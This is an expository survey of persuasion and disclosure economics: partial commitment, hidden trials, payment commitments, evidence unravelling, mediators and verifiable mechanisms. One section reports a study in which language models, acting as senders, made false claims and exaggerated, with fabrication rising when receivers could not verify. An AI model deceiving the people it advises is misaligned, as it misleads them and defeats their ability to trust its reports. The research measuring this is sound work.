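*Dynamic cheap talk without feedback* studies repeated advice when the receiver never learns how it turned out. If the cases are independent of one another, the receiver cannot detect any deviation that preserves the message frequencies. Even after long experience, the receiver can only use a tally of the messages, as in the setting that Lin and Liu describe.

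### A rule that binds some of the time

An institution may usually follow its rule but sometimes give in to pressure. *Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment* (Min, 2021) and *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) model this partial commitment. The sender announces a disclosure rule, which produces the message with probability *x*. Otherwise, the sender sees the state and sends whatever message it likes. The receiver knows *x* but cannot tell whether the rule produced a particular message.

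When the letter-writer is free of the rule, every student gets a "hire". If the rule itself recommends a share *w* of weak students, a weak student gets a recommendation with probability *xw* + (1 − *x*). The employer will follow recommendations only if this is at most 1/2, which means that

*w* ≤ 1 − 1/(2*x*).

With full commitment, the rule can recommend half of the weak students. At *x* = 0.8, it can recommend only 3/8 of them, and at *x* = 1/2, none. The adviser's average payoff is 2/3 in all three cases, because the stricter rule exactly offsets the letters written outside it. If *x* is slightly below 1/2, even a completely honest rule can't offset those letters, so the employer hires nobody and the adviser's payoff drops from 2/3 to 0.

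Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a "collapse of trust". In their model, the sender cares only about the receiver's action, and a collapse always occurs at some prior and some *x* unless revealing the truth would always get the sender its favourite outcome. The drop rarely comes at *x* = 1, so a sender whose commitment is nearly perfect usually loses little from a slight doubt.

The employer gets 0 from the adviser's letters at every value of *x*. Lipnowski and colleagues show, with an example about a central bank, that other receivers can do better when the sender is less credible. A firm can make a large investment (2), a small one (1) or none (0), and the country's leader wants as much investment as possible. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment gains the firm 1 in a good economy and loses it 1 in a bad one, while a small investment gains 3/4 or loses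 1/4. The firm therefore invests 2 if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, 0 if it is less than 25% sure, and 1 otherwise.

The leader asks the central bank for a report, and the bank resists the leader's interference with probability *x*. If *x* = 1, the leader does best when the bank reports "good" three times in four if the economy is good and one time in four if it is bad. The firm invests 2 after "good" and 1 after "bad", or 1.5 on average. Its expected profit is 1/2 after "good" and 0 after "bad", or 1/4 on average, which is what it could earn from a small investment without any report.

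At *x* = 2/3, the same report would fail because if the firm invested 2 after "good", the leader would send "good" whenever the bank gave in, and the firm would no longer be 75% sure. The leader's best response is to commission a fully honest report. The firm then receives "good" whenever the economy is good and one time in three when it is bad, so "good" makes it exactly 75% sure. It invests 2 after "good" and nothing after "bad", which raises its average profit to 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

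| Probability that the bank resists | Leader's payoff | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 or more | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| less than 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The firm does best when the bank is just strong enough for an honest report to be believable. If the bank is any weaker, the report becomes worthless and the firm makes its usual small investment.

Mistrust helps the firm because a fully credible leader sometimes says "bad" when the economy is good. After hearing "bad", the firm still thinks there is a 25% chance that the economy is good, so it makes a small investment that it would have avoided if it had known the economy was bad. A less credible leader has to be franker about bad news to keep "good" persuasive. The letter-writer cannot make "don't hire" any franker, because it already proves that a student is weak.

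The sender never gains from having less commitment. According to Lipnowski and colleagues, Min shows this in a more general model and also finds that, in Crawford and Sobel's standard example, even a small chance that the sender is bound by the promised rule makes both sides better off than under cheap talk.

### Testing advice without seeing the rule

The firm knew what report the leader had ordered and how likely the bank was to resist, but users of a recommendation platform may not know its rule or its objective. In Zhang and Li's (2026) *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, a trusted certifier gives such a receiver a sample of recommendations, along with the true state in each case. The receiver then decides whether to follow a new recommendation.

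Suppose the letter-writer's rule binds 80% of the time, and the employer thinks the letter-writer is equally likely to be careful or lax. A careful letter-writer's rule is to recommend a quarter of the weak students, and a lax one's is to recommend three quarters. Including letters written outside the rule, a careful letter-writer recommends 40% of weak students and a lax one recommends 80%. The average is 60%, above the 50% limit, so the employer should ignore the letters.

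Now the certifier reveals what the adviser did with five weak students. Each recommendation halves the odds that the adviser is careful, and each decision not to recommend triples them. If the adviser recommended two of the five, the odds are nearly seven to one that the adviser is careful. The employer then expects the adviser to recommend 45% of weak students and should follow the advice. If the adviser recommended three, the expected share is 59%, and the employer should still ignore the advice.

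Zhang and Li prove that following the recommendations is an equilibrium when the sample passes a test of this kind. The receiver needs to know only how well the recommendations match the states, not which recommendations the rule produced.

The proof depends heavily on the certifier. It assumes that the sender cannot influence the sample and must keep the same rule afterwards. An adviser who could behave well only during the audit would defeat the test. Zhang and Li also take the rule as given, so they don't explain why a self-interested sender would adopt one that passes.

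### Studies that nobody sees

A sender can report one study exactly as promised and still mislead by running others and hiding the disappointing results. Drug companies must register some trials in advance, but they can run more after a drug is approved. Dai and colleagues cite a review of 4,209 trials that had to report results to the American drug regulator in 2018 and 2019, which found that only 40.9% met the one-year deadline.

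In the paper's main example, the receiver can take action 0, 2 or 3, and the sender's payoff equals the action. The receiver chooses 0 if the probability of the good state is below 1/3, 3 if it is above 2/3, and 2 in between. Suppose the two states are equally likely and the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour. The sender's best public study then moves the receiver's probability of the good state to either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal chance, for an average payoff of 2.5.

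When the receiver believes the good state has probability 1/3, the sender has a reason to run a second study that reveals the state. If the state is good, the sender can publish the result and raise the action from 2 to 3. If it is bad, the sender can keep quiet and hope that the action stays at 2. But a receiver who anticipates this will treat silence as bad news. If the receiver thinks there was a 10% chance that the sender ran such a study, silence lowers the probability of the good state from 0.33 to 0.31, and the receiver chooses action 0.

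Dai and colleagues show that the sender's loss depends on the receiver's uncertainty about how many extra studies the sender can run. If everyone knows the number is two, the sender can run two uninformative studies and publish both, which proves it isn't hiding any extra studies. If the receiver is almost certain of the number, there is an equilibrium in which the sender loses very little. But with enough uncertainty, the sender gets less than its full-commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

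The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example does not face this problem, and neither does the letter-writer. After the prosecutor's investigation, the judge either convicts or knows that the defendant is innocent. No extra test could help the prosecutor in either case, so the judge has no reason to wonder about hidden ones.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) constructs equilibria in which a sender who can choose what to disclose does as well as with full commitment. If the sender discloses something unexpected, the receiver adopts a sceptical belief that is consistent with the evidence, so the sender has no reason to depart from the plan. But in the three-action example, a second study could prove that the state is good, and even a sceptical receiver would then have to choose 3.

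### Penalties in place of promises

A court can enforce a promised refund more easily than a promise to let a coin toss decide what a letter says. In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, Geffner (2026) studies players who commit to payments instead of disclosure rules. The payments depend on the receiver's action and the true state, which someone must be able to verify afterwards. For example, a shopkeeper who knows whether a product works can promise a refund if it is defective.

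The simplest way for the adviser to use such payments is to agree to pay a fine of 2 to a third party whenever an employer hires a weak student. Recommending a weak student would then cost the adviser more than the 1 it brings in, so the adviser would recommend only excellent students. The adviser would earn 1/3 on average, the same as under full honesty.

A contract with a lottery does better. Suppose the fine applies to each student with probability 1/2, and only the adviser learns the result before writing. The adviser recommends a weak student only when there is no fine, so half of the weak students get a recommendation. Employers know the odds and follow the advice, so the adviser gets 2/3 and never pays the fine. The lottery replaces the coin toss in the original rule, and the fine gives the adviser a reason to respect the result. Geffner proves that a sender can match its Bayesian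 persuasion payoff this way in any game with finitely many states and actions. However, someone has to record each draw, or the adviser could always claim that no fine applied.

The adviser could also give no advice and instead pay employers 1/2 for every weak student they hire. Hiring everyone is then worth 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/2 = 0 to employers, so they are willing to do it. The adviser gets 1 per student and pays out 1/3 on average, which again leaves 2/3. The employers learn nothing about the students, but the payment gives them insurance against a bad hire.

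Receivers can make promises too. Geffner describes a technician who knows whether an appliance can be repaired but earns more by selling a new one. The owner can promise a large enough tip for a successful repair to cover the difference.

When both sides can make such promises, the order in which they commit affects the total payoff. If the receiver commits first, some equilibrium always maximizes the total, and a computer can find it quickly. But other equilibria may give a lower total than the players could have had without any payments. If both sides commit at the same time, each may use payments to steer the outcome in its own favor, and the total can again fall below that of every equilibrium of the original game.

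Randomness also makes the sender's contract easier to compute. Finding the best fixed schedule of payments is NP-hard even when the receiver has only two actions, but a computer can quickly find the best lottery over such schedules. With two actions, that lottery needs at most two schedules.

### What people do with partial commitment

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested partial commitment on 384 undergraduates at New York University. In each round, a computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Red balls correspond to the excellent students in the letter example, and a receiver should guess red only if at least 50% sure that the ball is red.

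The sender first set a public rule for what to say about each colour. After seeing the ball, the sender could secretly revise the message. Both players knew the probability (20%, 80% or 100%) that the computer would use the public rule instead of the revised message. Senders could say anything in three of the six treatments, while in the other three they could send an empty message but could not name the wrong colour. Each person took part in one treatment, as either a sender or a receiver, and played 25 rounds with changing partners.

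To measure how much information senders provided, the researchers calculated the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly Bayesian receiver would make. A value of 0 means no useful information, and 1 means full disclosure. The observed values come from the last ten rounds.

| Messages | Chance that the rule binds | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any message | 20% | 0 | 0.00 |
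| Any message | 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Any message | 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| True or empty | 20% | 1 | 0.90 |
| True or empty | 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| True or empty | 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Commitment should make senders more informative when they can lie, because it gives receivers a reason to believe them, but less informative when they can't. A sender who can't lie and hasn't committed to a rule will report a red ball, so the receiver can infer that an empty message means blue. A fully committed sender can instead promise to send an empty message for every red ball and half of the blue ones. An empty message then works like the adviser's "hire" and leaves the receiver 50% sure that the ball is red.

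Information changed in the predicted direction in both cases. Senders also behaved differently once they could revise their messages. When they were free to lie and the rule was binding 80% of the time, their public rules scored 0.43 and their secret revisions 0.02. When they had to be truthful, the public rules scored 0.83 and the revisions 0.99.

Receivers also responded to commitment. When senders could lie, receivers guessed red more often if the public rule implied that a "red" message was more than 50% reliable. The difference was 40 percentage points when the rule was always binding, but only 6 when it was binding 20% of the time.

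The sizes of the effects did not match the theory. When the rule always binds, it should make no difference whether senders can lie, yet those who couldn't lie scored 0.77 and those who could scored only 0.34. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness", in which senders choose a public rule as if it would never bind. When the rule had an 80% chance of binding and lying was allowed, about 30% of strategies were to say "red" for almost every ball, in both the public rule and the revision. Only a more honest public rule could have made receivers believe these senders. In the matching treatment without lying, 33% of strategies revealed every red ball, although senders would have earned more by hiding some of them.

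A dislike of lying can't explain the gap, because it would have made senders more informative when they were free to lie. The experiment doesn't show why some senders ignored their power to commit. They may have misunderstood it or found it harder to plan a whole rule than to pick a message for a ball they could see.

Receivers' behaviour explains only about a third of the gap. Receivers did not switch sharply to guessing red at 50%, so leaving them exactly at that threshold was a mistake. When lying was possible and the rule was always binding, the most profitable rule against these receivers would have called about 37% of blue balls red, instead of the 50% that theory recommends. Real senders gave even less information than the theory predicts.

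For receivers facing senders like these, a ban on false messages helped more than a binding rule. Senders who could not lie scored 0.90 even when their public rule bound them only one time in five, compared with 0.34 for senders who could lie but had to follow their rule every time.

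## Evidence that cannot be forged

Many real senders can withhold a fact but can't fake it, like the students in the New York experiment who could not lie. A car seller can hide an inspection report but can't easily forge one, and a graduate can leave a grade off an application but can't change the university's record of it. Economists call such information verifiable, or hard, evidence. It establishes facts about the world, such as a car's condition, but showing that a strategy is an equilibrium takes a different kind of proof.

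A receiver who gets hard evidence can believe it without trusting the sender. The difficulty is deciding what to think when the sender says nothing.

### Why silence can reveal everything

The standard sources for the unravelling argument are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Suppose a seller's product has quality 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely. The seller can prove the quality at no cost or stay silent. Buyers compete, so the price equals the quality they expect.

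1. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 2.5. A seller with quality 4 would rather prove it and get 4.
2. Buyers would then know that a silent seller has quality 1, 2 or 3, and would pay 2. A seller with quality 3 would rather prove it and get 3.
3. Silence would now mean quality 1 or 2 and fetch 1.5, so a seller with quality 2 would disclose too.
4. Only quality 1 is left. Silence fetches 1, the same as disclosure.

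The argument works for any number of quality levels. If sellers of different quality stay silent, buyers pay them all the same price, based on the group's average quality. The best seller in the group is above that average and would gain by disclosing, so in equilibrium buyers learn every seller's quality.

Milgrom's salesman has several pieces of data about his product and can make any true statement about them, even a vague one. He can't lie, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him or because the law forbids false advertising. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that the salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". In the example, a buyer who hears "at least 2" pays 2, so a seller with quality 3 or 4 has a reason to be more precise.

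A buyer who pays only for the worst quality consistent with the evidence can never overpay, whatever the seller intends. Such evidence would also protect the employer in the letter-writing example. If excellent students could prove they were excellent, the employer would hire only them and gain 1/3 per student, compared with 0 under the adviser's best disclosure rule.

### What stops the unravelling

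In practice, firms don't volunteer everything that affects their value, defendants often stay silent, and politicians sometimes withhold their tax returns (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). The unravelling argument can fail if disclosure isn't free, if the receiver doesn't know that the sender has the evidence, or if the receiver isn't sceptical.

Suppose a seller has to pay 0.6 for a test that proves the quality. If sellers with quality 1 and 2 both stay silent, silence fetches 1.5. A seller with quality 2 would keep only 1.4 after paying for the test, so silence is better. A seller with quality 3 would keep 2.4 and pays for it. Buyers are right on average about silent sellers but can't tell the two qualities apart. (In another equilibrium, only quality 1 stays silent. Silence then fetches just 1, which makes the test worthwhile for quality 2.)

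Now suppose that proof is free but half of the sellers at each quality don't have any. Sellers who can prove that their quality is 1 or 2 can then stay silent and hide among those who have no proof. Buyers pay about 2.17 for a silent seller's product, which helps a seller who is hiding proof of quality 1 and hurts one who has quality 4 but can't prove it. Even if 90% of sellers had proof, a seller with quality 1 could still get 1.46 by staying silent. This problem is hard to escape because sellers who have no proof usually can't show that they have none. A receiver who doesn't know how many studies a sender has run faces a similar difficulty.

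Finally, suppose that all sellers have free proof, but buyers infer nothing from silence and pay 2.5 for any product whose seller stays silent. Sellers with quality 3 and 4 disclose, and the rest stay silent. Buyers then pay 2.5 for products worth 1.5 on average.

| Change to the example | Who stays silent | Price of silence | Average quality of silent sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | quality 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
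| proof costs 0.6 | qualities 1 and 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| half of sellers have no proof | qualities 1 and 2, and everyone without proof | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| buyers read nothing into silence | qualities 1 and 2 | 2.50 | 1.50 |

Buyers lose money on average only in the last case. In the two cases above it, they know less than they would like, but the price they pay is fair given what they know.

The CLS Blue Sky Blog post adds that senders may be unsure what their audience prefers. If some voters would admire a large income on a tax return and others would resent it, a politician can't be sure that publishing the return will help, so the unravelling may never start.

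### Whether people are sceptical enough

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' guesses and stated beliefs suggest that many were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback.

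A receiver can be suspicious of silence but not suspicious enough. In the example with four qualities, buyers who pay 2.1 for a silent seller's product have marked it down from 2.5, but a seller with quality 2 will still stay silent because disclosure pays only if that price falls below 2. This suggests why feedback helps. Buyers who keep finding that silent sellers' products are worth 1.5 on average will eventually offer 1.5. Sellers with quality 2 will then disclose, and the price for silent sellers' products will fall again. Buyers can learn this only if they find out the quality of products whose sellers said nothing.

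The high scores of the New York senders who could not lie don't contradict this finding, because those scores measure how informative the senders were, not whether receivers drew the right conclusions.

### A mediator who collects the evidence

Senders often lose from unravelling, because they can no longer pass off some weak cases as good ones. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Mediated Disclosure*, show that a mediator can restore this advantage. The mediator publicly commits to a rule, possibly random, that turns whatever the sender submits into a signal. The sender then learns its type (the private information it might prove) and chooses what to submit. The receiver sees only the signal. The sender makes no commitment and can always submit nothing.

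Suppose students now apply for jobs through a careers office, and each has a transcript proving whether they are excellent or weak. As before, one student in three is excellent. The office recommends every student who proves excellence, a randomly chosen half of those who prove weakness, and none who withhold their transcripts. Weak students have a 1/2 chance of a recommendation if they submit their transcript and no chance otherwise, so even they submit theirs. A recommendation then means the same as one of the adviser's best letters, so the employer is willing to hire.

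Students get jobs two thirds of the time, which matches the adviser's payoff with full commitment. If they sent their transcripts straight to employers, only the excellent third would get jobs. But the employer's payoff is 0, compared with 1/3 if students sent their transcripts directly, because the office decides how much of the hard evidence to pass on.

The mediator now has to make the commitment instead of the sender. Employers have to believe that the office turns down half of the weak students. If the office earned a fee for each placement, it would have the same temptation as the letter-writer.

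Whitmeyer and Zhang's main theorem applies when the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action. In that case, a mediator can induce every obedient outcome, whatever the receiver's payoffs, if and only if each type has a message that no other type can send, a condition called complete provability. To induce a given outcome, the mediator asks each type for its exclusive message and then recommends actions with the probabilities the outcome assigns to that type. If the sender sends any other message, the mediator recommends the action the sender likes least among those it would otherwise recommend, so no type gains by holding back its evidence.

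Without complete provability, mediation can fail. Suppose weak students have a document proving that they are weak, but excellent students have nothing to show. A weak student can also submit nothing and so have at least as good a chance of a recommendation as an excellent one. The employer follows recommendations only if excellent students are at least twice as likely to get them as weak ones. No mediator can achieve that, so nobody gets hired.

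| Students who can prove their type | Average student's payoff without a mediator | With a mediator | With full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| only excellent ones | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| only weak ones | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The second row shows that a mediator does not always need complete provability. Proof of excellence is enough for this employer, but a remedial course meant only for weak students would need proof of weakness. The theorem requires complete provability because it covers every possible receiver. If the aim is only to help the sender with at least one receiver, a single message that rules out at least one type is enough.

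When different types want different things, the mediator may also be unable to deter them from withholding evidence. Suppose an employer doesn't mind whether two graduates work in London or Paris, but one graduate wants London and the other wants Paris. Sending each to the city they like less is an obedient outcome, because the employer is indifferent. But if a graduate submits no evidence, the mediator can't tell which one it is and must use the same lottery over the cities for both. At least one graduate will then have some chance of getting their preferred city and will withhold the evidence. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that the mediator can induce every obedient outcome only if there is complete provability and no two types rank a pair of actions in opposite orders.

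### Computing what to show and what to ask for

*Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2024) studies how hard it is to compute good strategies when the available evidence depends on the state. The receiver accepts or rejects a case and gets a payoff of 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. The sender gets 1 whenever the receiver accepts.

If neither side can commit, a computer can find an equilibrium in polynomial time. The problem becomes much harder if the sender commits to a rule for choosing which evidence to show. Unless P = NP, the share of the best payoff that a polynomial-time method can guarantee shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the number of states.

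The hard part is deciding which pieces of evidence should persuade the receiver. Once the sender has decided, a linear program finds the best probabilities. The difficulty disappears if the sender can stay silent in every state, because silence can then replace every other message that has the same effect on the receiver. This leaves only two cases to compare, one where silence persuades the receiver and one where it doesn't. Most real senders can stay silent, so the easy version is probably more common.

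The receiver can also commit by announcing which evidence it will accept. Suppose half of all applicants are excellent and have both a diploma and a reference, while the rest have only a reference. An employer who announces that it will accept only diplomas will always make the right decision. Without that commitment, there can also be an equilibrium in which everyone sends a reference and the employer, who is 50% sure that each applicant is excellent, hires them all and is right half the time.

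The employer's announcement is also believable without enforcement. Hoefer and colleagues cite Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein's result that there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver follows its best policy. By contrast, a sender who has committed to its best rule may want to break it.

Finding the receiver's best policy can be hard, though. Accepting everything or rejecting everything, whichever is better, gives the right decision at least half the time. Guaranteeing any fixed fraction above one half of the best result is NP-hard, even when the sender can stay silent. When each state offers at most two pieces of evidence, the researchers' method guarantees about 91% of the best result. If the sender can prove any true statement, as Milgrom's salesman can, the best policy is easy to find. The receiver accepts only proof that the case is a particular acceptable one, and is always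 right.

| Who commits | General case | If silence is always possible |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | equilibrium in polynomial time | equilibrium in polynomial time |
| sender | almost no useful guarantee | best rule in polynomial time |
| receiver | half of the best | half of the best |

### Language models that can check some claims

Most real messages mix claims that the receiver can check with claims that it can't. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, built a game with both kinds and had five language models play it against each other as both senders and receivers. The sender saw the true values of 12 or 24 attributes of a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. It chose which attributes to make claims about, with a small penalty for each claim, and added a short persuasive statement. Half of the attributes were checkable, but the receiver could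 check only a few of them in each game, and checking carried a penalty. It then estimated all of the attributes. If a fully reliable check exposed a false claim, the sender lost its whole reward for persuasion.

To isolate the effect of verification, the researchers varied how much the receiver could check in one pair, with Grok-4.1-Fast as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When the receiver could check nothing, the sender's false claims increased sharply. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of every attribute that the sender disclosed, false claims mostly disappeared, but the sender left out more unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with full verification and least accurate with none.

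Removing verification may not explain the whole increase in false claims, because the researchers made claims free at the same time. A sender has a reason to make more claims when they are free, and the researchers' measure of fabrication adds up the errors across all claims.

The models reacted to silence similarly to Jin and colleagues' receivers. Mahmud and colleagues compared the receivers' estimates of omitted attributes with the averages they should have expected before reading the message. With 12 attributes, all five models guessed only slightly below those averages. With 24, at least three treated an omission as almost uninformative. Some leniency was reasonable in this game, because a sender might leave out a good fact to avoid the cost of claiming it.

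Honest senders did nearly as well as the best senders, which often lied or exaggerated. GPT-4.1-mini made no false claims and averaged 0.46, compared with 0.52 for the best. Gemini-3-Flash left out the most information and earned the least as a sender, at 0.45. Mahmud and colleagues attribute this to its silence making receivers suspicious, but its written statements were also unconvincing, scoring about 1 out of 5 when the others scored nearly 4.

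Receivers could also lose by checking too much. In the games with 12 attributes, GPT-4.1-mini's estimates were about as accurate as the other models' (0.83), but it spent 1.03 on checks while the others spent 0.28 to 0.46, and it ended with an average payoff of −0.20. Grok-4.1-Fast also overspent. When the researchers told it how often the most successful receivers had checked each attribute, and capped its budget accordingly, its spending on checks in the larger games fell by 19% and its payoff rose by 6%.

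## Proving that a strategy or a mechanism is what the designer says

A designer who says that honest bidding is a bidder's best strategy, or that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium, is making a mathematical claim and can support it with a proof. A player who can check the proof, or run a program that checks it, doesn't have to take the designer's word for the mathematics. Row did this on a small scale by confirming that the maximin strategy guaranteed 1/5.

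### An equilibrium with its proof attached

*Rationality authority for provable rational behavior* (Dolev, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2011) proposes a computer system for checking advice about games. The inventor of a game publishes it, advises the players to use a particular equilibrium, and supplies a proof. Players adopt the advice only after a standard proof-checking procedure has confirmed it. They get the procedure from providers they trust by reputation, so they can rely on the check even if the inventor is biased. Some of the methods resemble zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so players can keep their preferences private.

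The system works because checking an equilibrium is much easier than finding one. No known polynomial-time method finds an equilibrium in every two-player game. But once the inventor recommends a mixed strategy to each player, the checker only has to calculate the expected payoff of each pure strategy against the other player's recommended mixture. The advice is an equilibrium if no pure strategy gives its player a higher payoff than the recommended mixture does. If each player has 100 pure strategies, an ordinary computer can check all 200 in a fraction of a second. For more general arguments, Bagnall et al. (2017) defined Nash equilibrium and several related concepts in the proof-checking program Coq.

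A proof that a strategy profile is an equilibrium shows only that no player gains by deviating alone. In Rowena and Colin's first game, (C, c) gave each player a payoff of 2 and (D, d) gave each a payoff of 1. Both are equilibria, so an inventor who preferred the worse one could supply a valid proof of it. An inventor could also send Rowena a proof of (C, c) and Colin a proof of (D, d). Both proofs would be valid, but Rowena would play C, Colin would play d, and both would get nothing. Publishing a single recommendation to all players prevents this mismatch.

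Even then, Rowena can't tell from the proof whether Colin will play c. He may not have run the checker, or may doubt that she has. A public proof can still help, because it removes one reason for each of them to expect the other to disobey. Dolev, Schiller and colleagues (2010) earlier suggested a "game authority", software that enforces rules chosen by an honest majority. It would stop Colin from making an illegal move, but not from playing d, which is legal.

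### When the other players don't matter

A designer can remove the need to predict what others will do by choosing rules that give each player a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. If honest reporting is a dominant strategy, economists call the mechanism truthful or strategy-proof.

The standard example is the second-price auction. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 to Rowena, and let *m* be the highest other bid. If she wins, she pays *m*, so her bid affects only whether she wins. She wants to win if *m* is below 10 and lose if it is above 10, and bidding 10 ensures both.

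A bid of 12 would change the result only if *m* were between 10 and 12, and she would then pay more than the item is worth to her. A bid of 8 would change it only if *m* were between 8 and 10, and she would then lose an item she could have bought for less than it is worth to her. If Colin bids 6, her honest bid of 10 wins the item for 6, a gain of 4.

Rowena can follow this argument without knowing anything about Colin. She still has to believe that the auctioneer will charge her the second-highest bid.

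### Letting a program check the mechanism

Few truthful mechanisms have such a short proof. Brânzei and Procaccia (2014), in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, ask why participants would believe that a mechanism is truthful. Participants could look up the published proof, or a computer could check the mechanism directly. But checking an arbitrary mechanism is extremely hard and may even be undecidable, meaning no program could always give the right answer.

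Brânzei and Procaccia therefore restrict the designer to a specified format for writing mechanisms. They construct an algorithm that can check any mechanism in that format, and then measure how good the checkable mechanisms can be.

The test case is choosing where to put a facility, such as a library on a long street. Each resident reports where they live and wants the library as close as possible. Suppose three residents live at 0, 3 and 9. If the planner uses the average of the reports, the library goes at 4, but the resident at 9 could move it to 9 by claiming to live at 24. If the planner uses the median, the library goes at 3, and the resident at 9 can move it only by reporting a number below 3, which would put it further away. The median also minimises the residents' total distance to the library, which is 9 in this example.

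The designer has to write the mechanism as a decision tree. Each branching point compares two reports, such as whether resident 1 reports a location further along the street than resident 2 does. Each endpoint, or leaf, gives a formula for the library's location. For every resident and every pair of leaves, the checking algorithm can use a linear program to determine whether a resident whose honest report leads to the first leaf could ever gain by a lie that leads to the second.

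A tree for the median of three reports has six leaves. There are three residents, 36 ordered pairs of leaves, and four combinations of which side of the library the resident is on in the two calculations, so the checker solves at most 432 small linear programs. If none of them has a solution, no resident can gain by lying.

This takes time polynomial in the size of the tree, but the tree for the median quickly becomes very large. With 101 residents, a program needs at least 50 comparisons to identify the median, so the tree needs at least 2⁵⁰ leaves, or about 10¹⁵. Brânzei and Procaccia prove that any algorithm that can check every such tree must inspect all the leaves in the worst case.

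A planner who wants residents to be able to check the mechanism must therefore use a smaller tree, which makes the library's location worse. With a truthful polynomial-size tree that uses no randomness, the total distance can be roughly *n*/log *n* times the minimum, where *n* is the number of residents. If the planner instead wants to minimise the longest distance anyone travels, making the mechanism checkable does not weaken the guarantee. A one-leaf tree that always uses resident 1's location keeps that distance within twice the minimum, and no truthful mechanism without randomness can guarantee better.

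Randomness removes most of the loss in total distance. The planner could pick a resident at random and put the library where that resident lives. In the example, the total distance would be 12, 9 or 15, for an average of 12, a third more than the minimum. With *n* residents, the average total distance is at most 2 − 2/*n* times the minimum. Brânzei and Procaccia show that other polynomial-size random mechanisms can get as close to the minimum as desired. These mechanisms are lotteries over truthful trees, so a resident has no reason to lie even after learning the result of the draw.

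But residents can't tell from the trees whether the draw was fair. A planner who lives near 9 could always pick the resident at 9 and claim the choice was random. Honesty would still be every resident's best strategy, although the library would end up in the wrong place.

### A proof the player need not read

*Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) allows much more complicated mechanisms by leaving the hard work to the designer, who constructs a formal proof that a program can check step by step. Players run the checker and don't have to understand the proof.

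Barthe and colleagues compare two runs of a program that calculates one bidder's gain. The bidder's true value and the other bids are the same in both runs, but the bidder reports honestly in the first and may report anything in the second. The mechanism is truthful if the gain in the first run is always at least as large as in the second. In the second-price auction against Colin's bid of 6, Rowena gains 4 in the honest run. In the other run, she gains 4 if she bids above 6 and nothing if she bids below it.

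The researchers used this approach to formally verify, for the first time, that the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism is truthful. This mechanism extends the second-price auction to many goods by charging each winner for the loss their presence causes the other bidders. They then verified a general construction that turns an algorithm for choosing outcomes into a mechanism in which reporting honestly is in participants' interest. Because the proof applies to the construction, it covers every mechanism built this way.

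The researchers wrote the construction as a program and annotated it, and automatic solvers then confirmed all but three of the facts the proof needed. The researchers proved two of those three in Coq. The third was a central step in the original mathematical argument, and they proved it with another tool by rewriting one program in stages into an equivalent one.

Honesty is best in a weaker sense for this construction than for the second-price auction. It maximises a player's expected payoff if the other players also report honestly and their values come from a known distribution, a property economists call Bayesian incentive compatibility. A player who accepts the proof must therefore still rely on beliefs about the others. As with published source code, the designer might also be running a different program from the one the proof covers.

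### The auctioneer who invents a bid

Suppose Rowena bids 10 and Colin bids 6. The auctioneer tells Rowena that she has won and that the second-highest bid was 9. She pays 9 instead of 6, and her gain falls from 4 to 1. She sees exactly what she would have seen if someone really had bid 9.

The proof that honest bidding is best is still correct, but the auctioneer is running a different auction from the one in the proof. If the auctioneer always charges the winner almost the full bid, Rowena is effectively in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. She would gain almost nothing by bidding her full value of 10. In a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, the equilibrium is to bid half of one's value, so Rowena should bid 5.

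Rowena loses her incentive to be honest because the auctioneer chooses the fake bid after seeing hers. If the auctioneer had decided in advance to add a fake bid of 9, that bid would act as a secret minimum price. Rowena might pay more, but bidding 10 would still be best for her.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, quote a Connecticut auctioneer who ran second-price auctions by post and admitted to charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next-highest bid was far lower. They also cite a trade newsletter's report that online advertising exchanges raised their minimum prices after bids arrived.

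To study such cheating, Akbarpour and Li assume that the auctioneer speaks to each bidder separately, as if by telephone. The auctioneer may break the rules only in ways that no single bidder could detect, so whatever a bidder sees must be what an honest auction would have produced for some set of bids by the others. An auction is credible if the auctioneer cannot gain from breaking the rules in these ways. The idea resembles Lin and Liu's test for disclosure rules.

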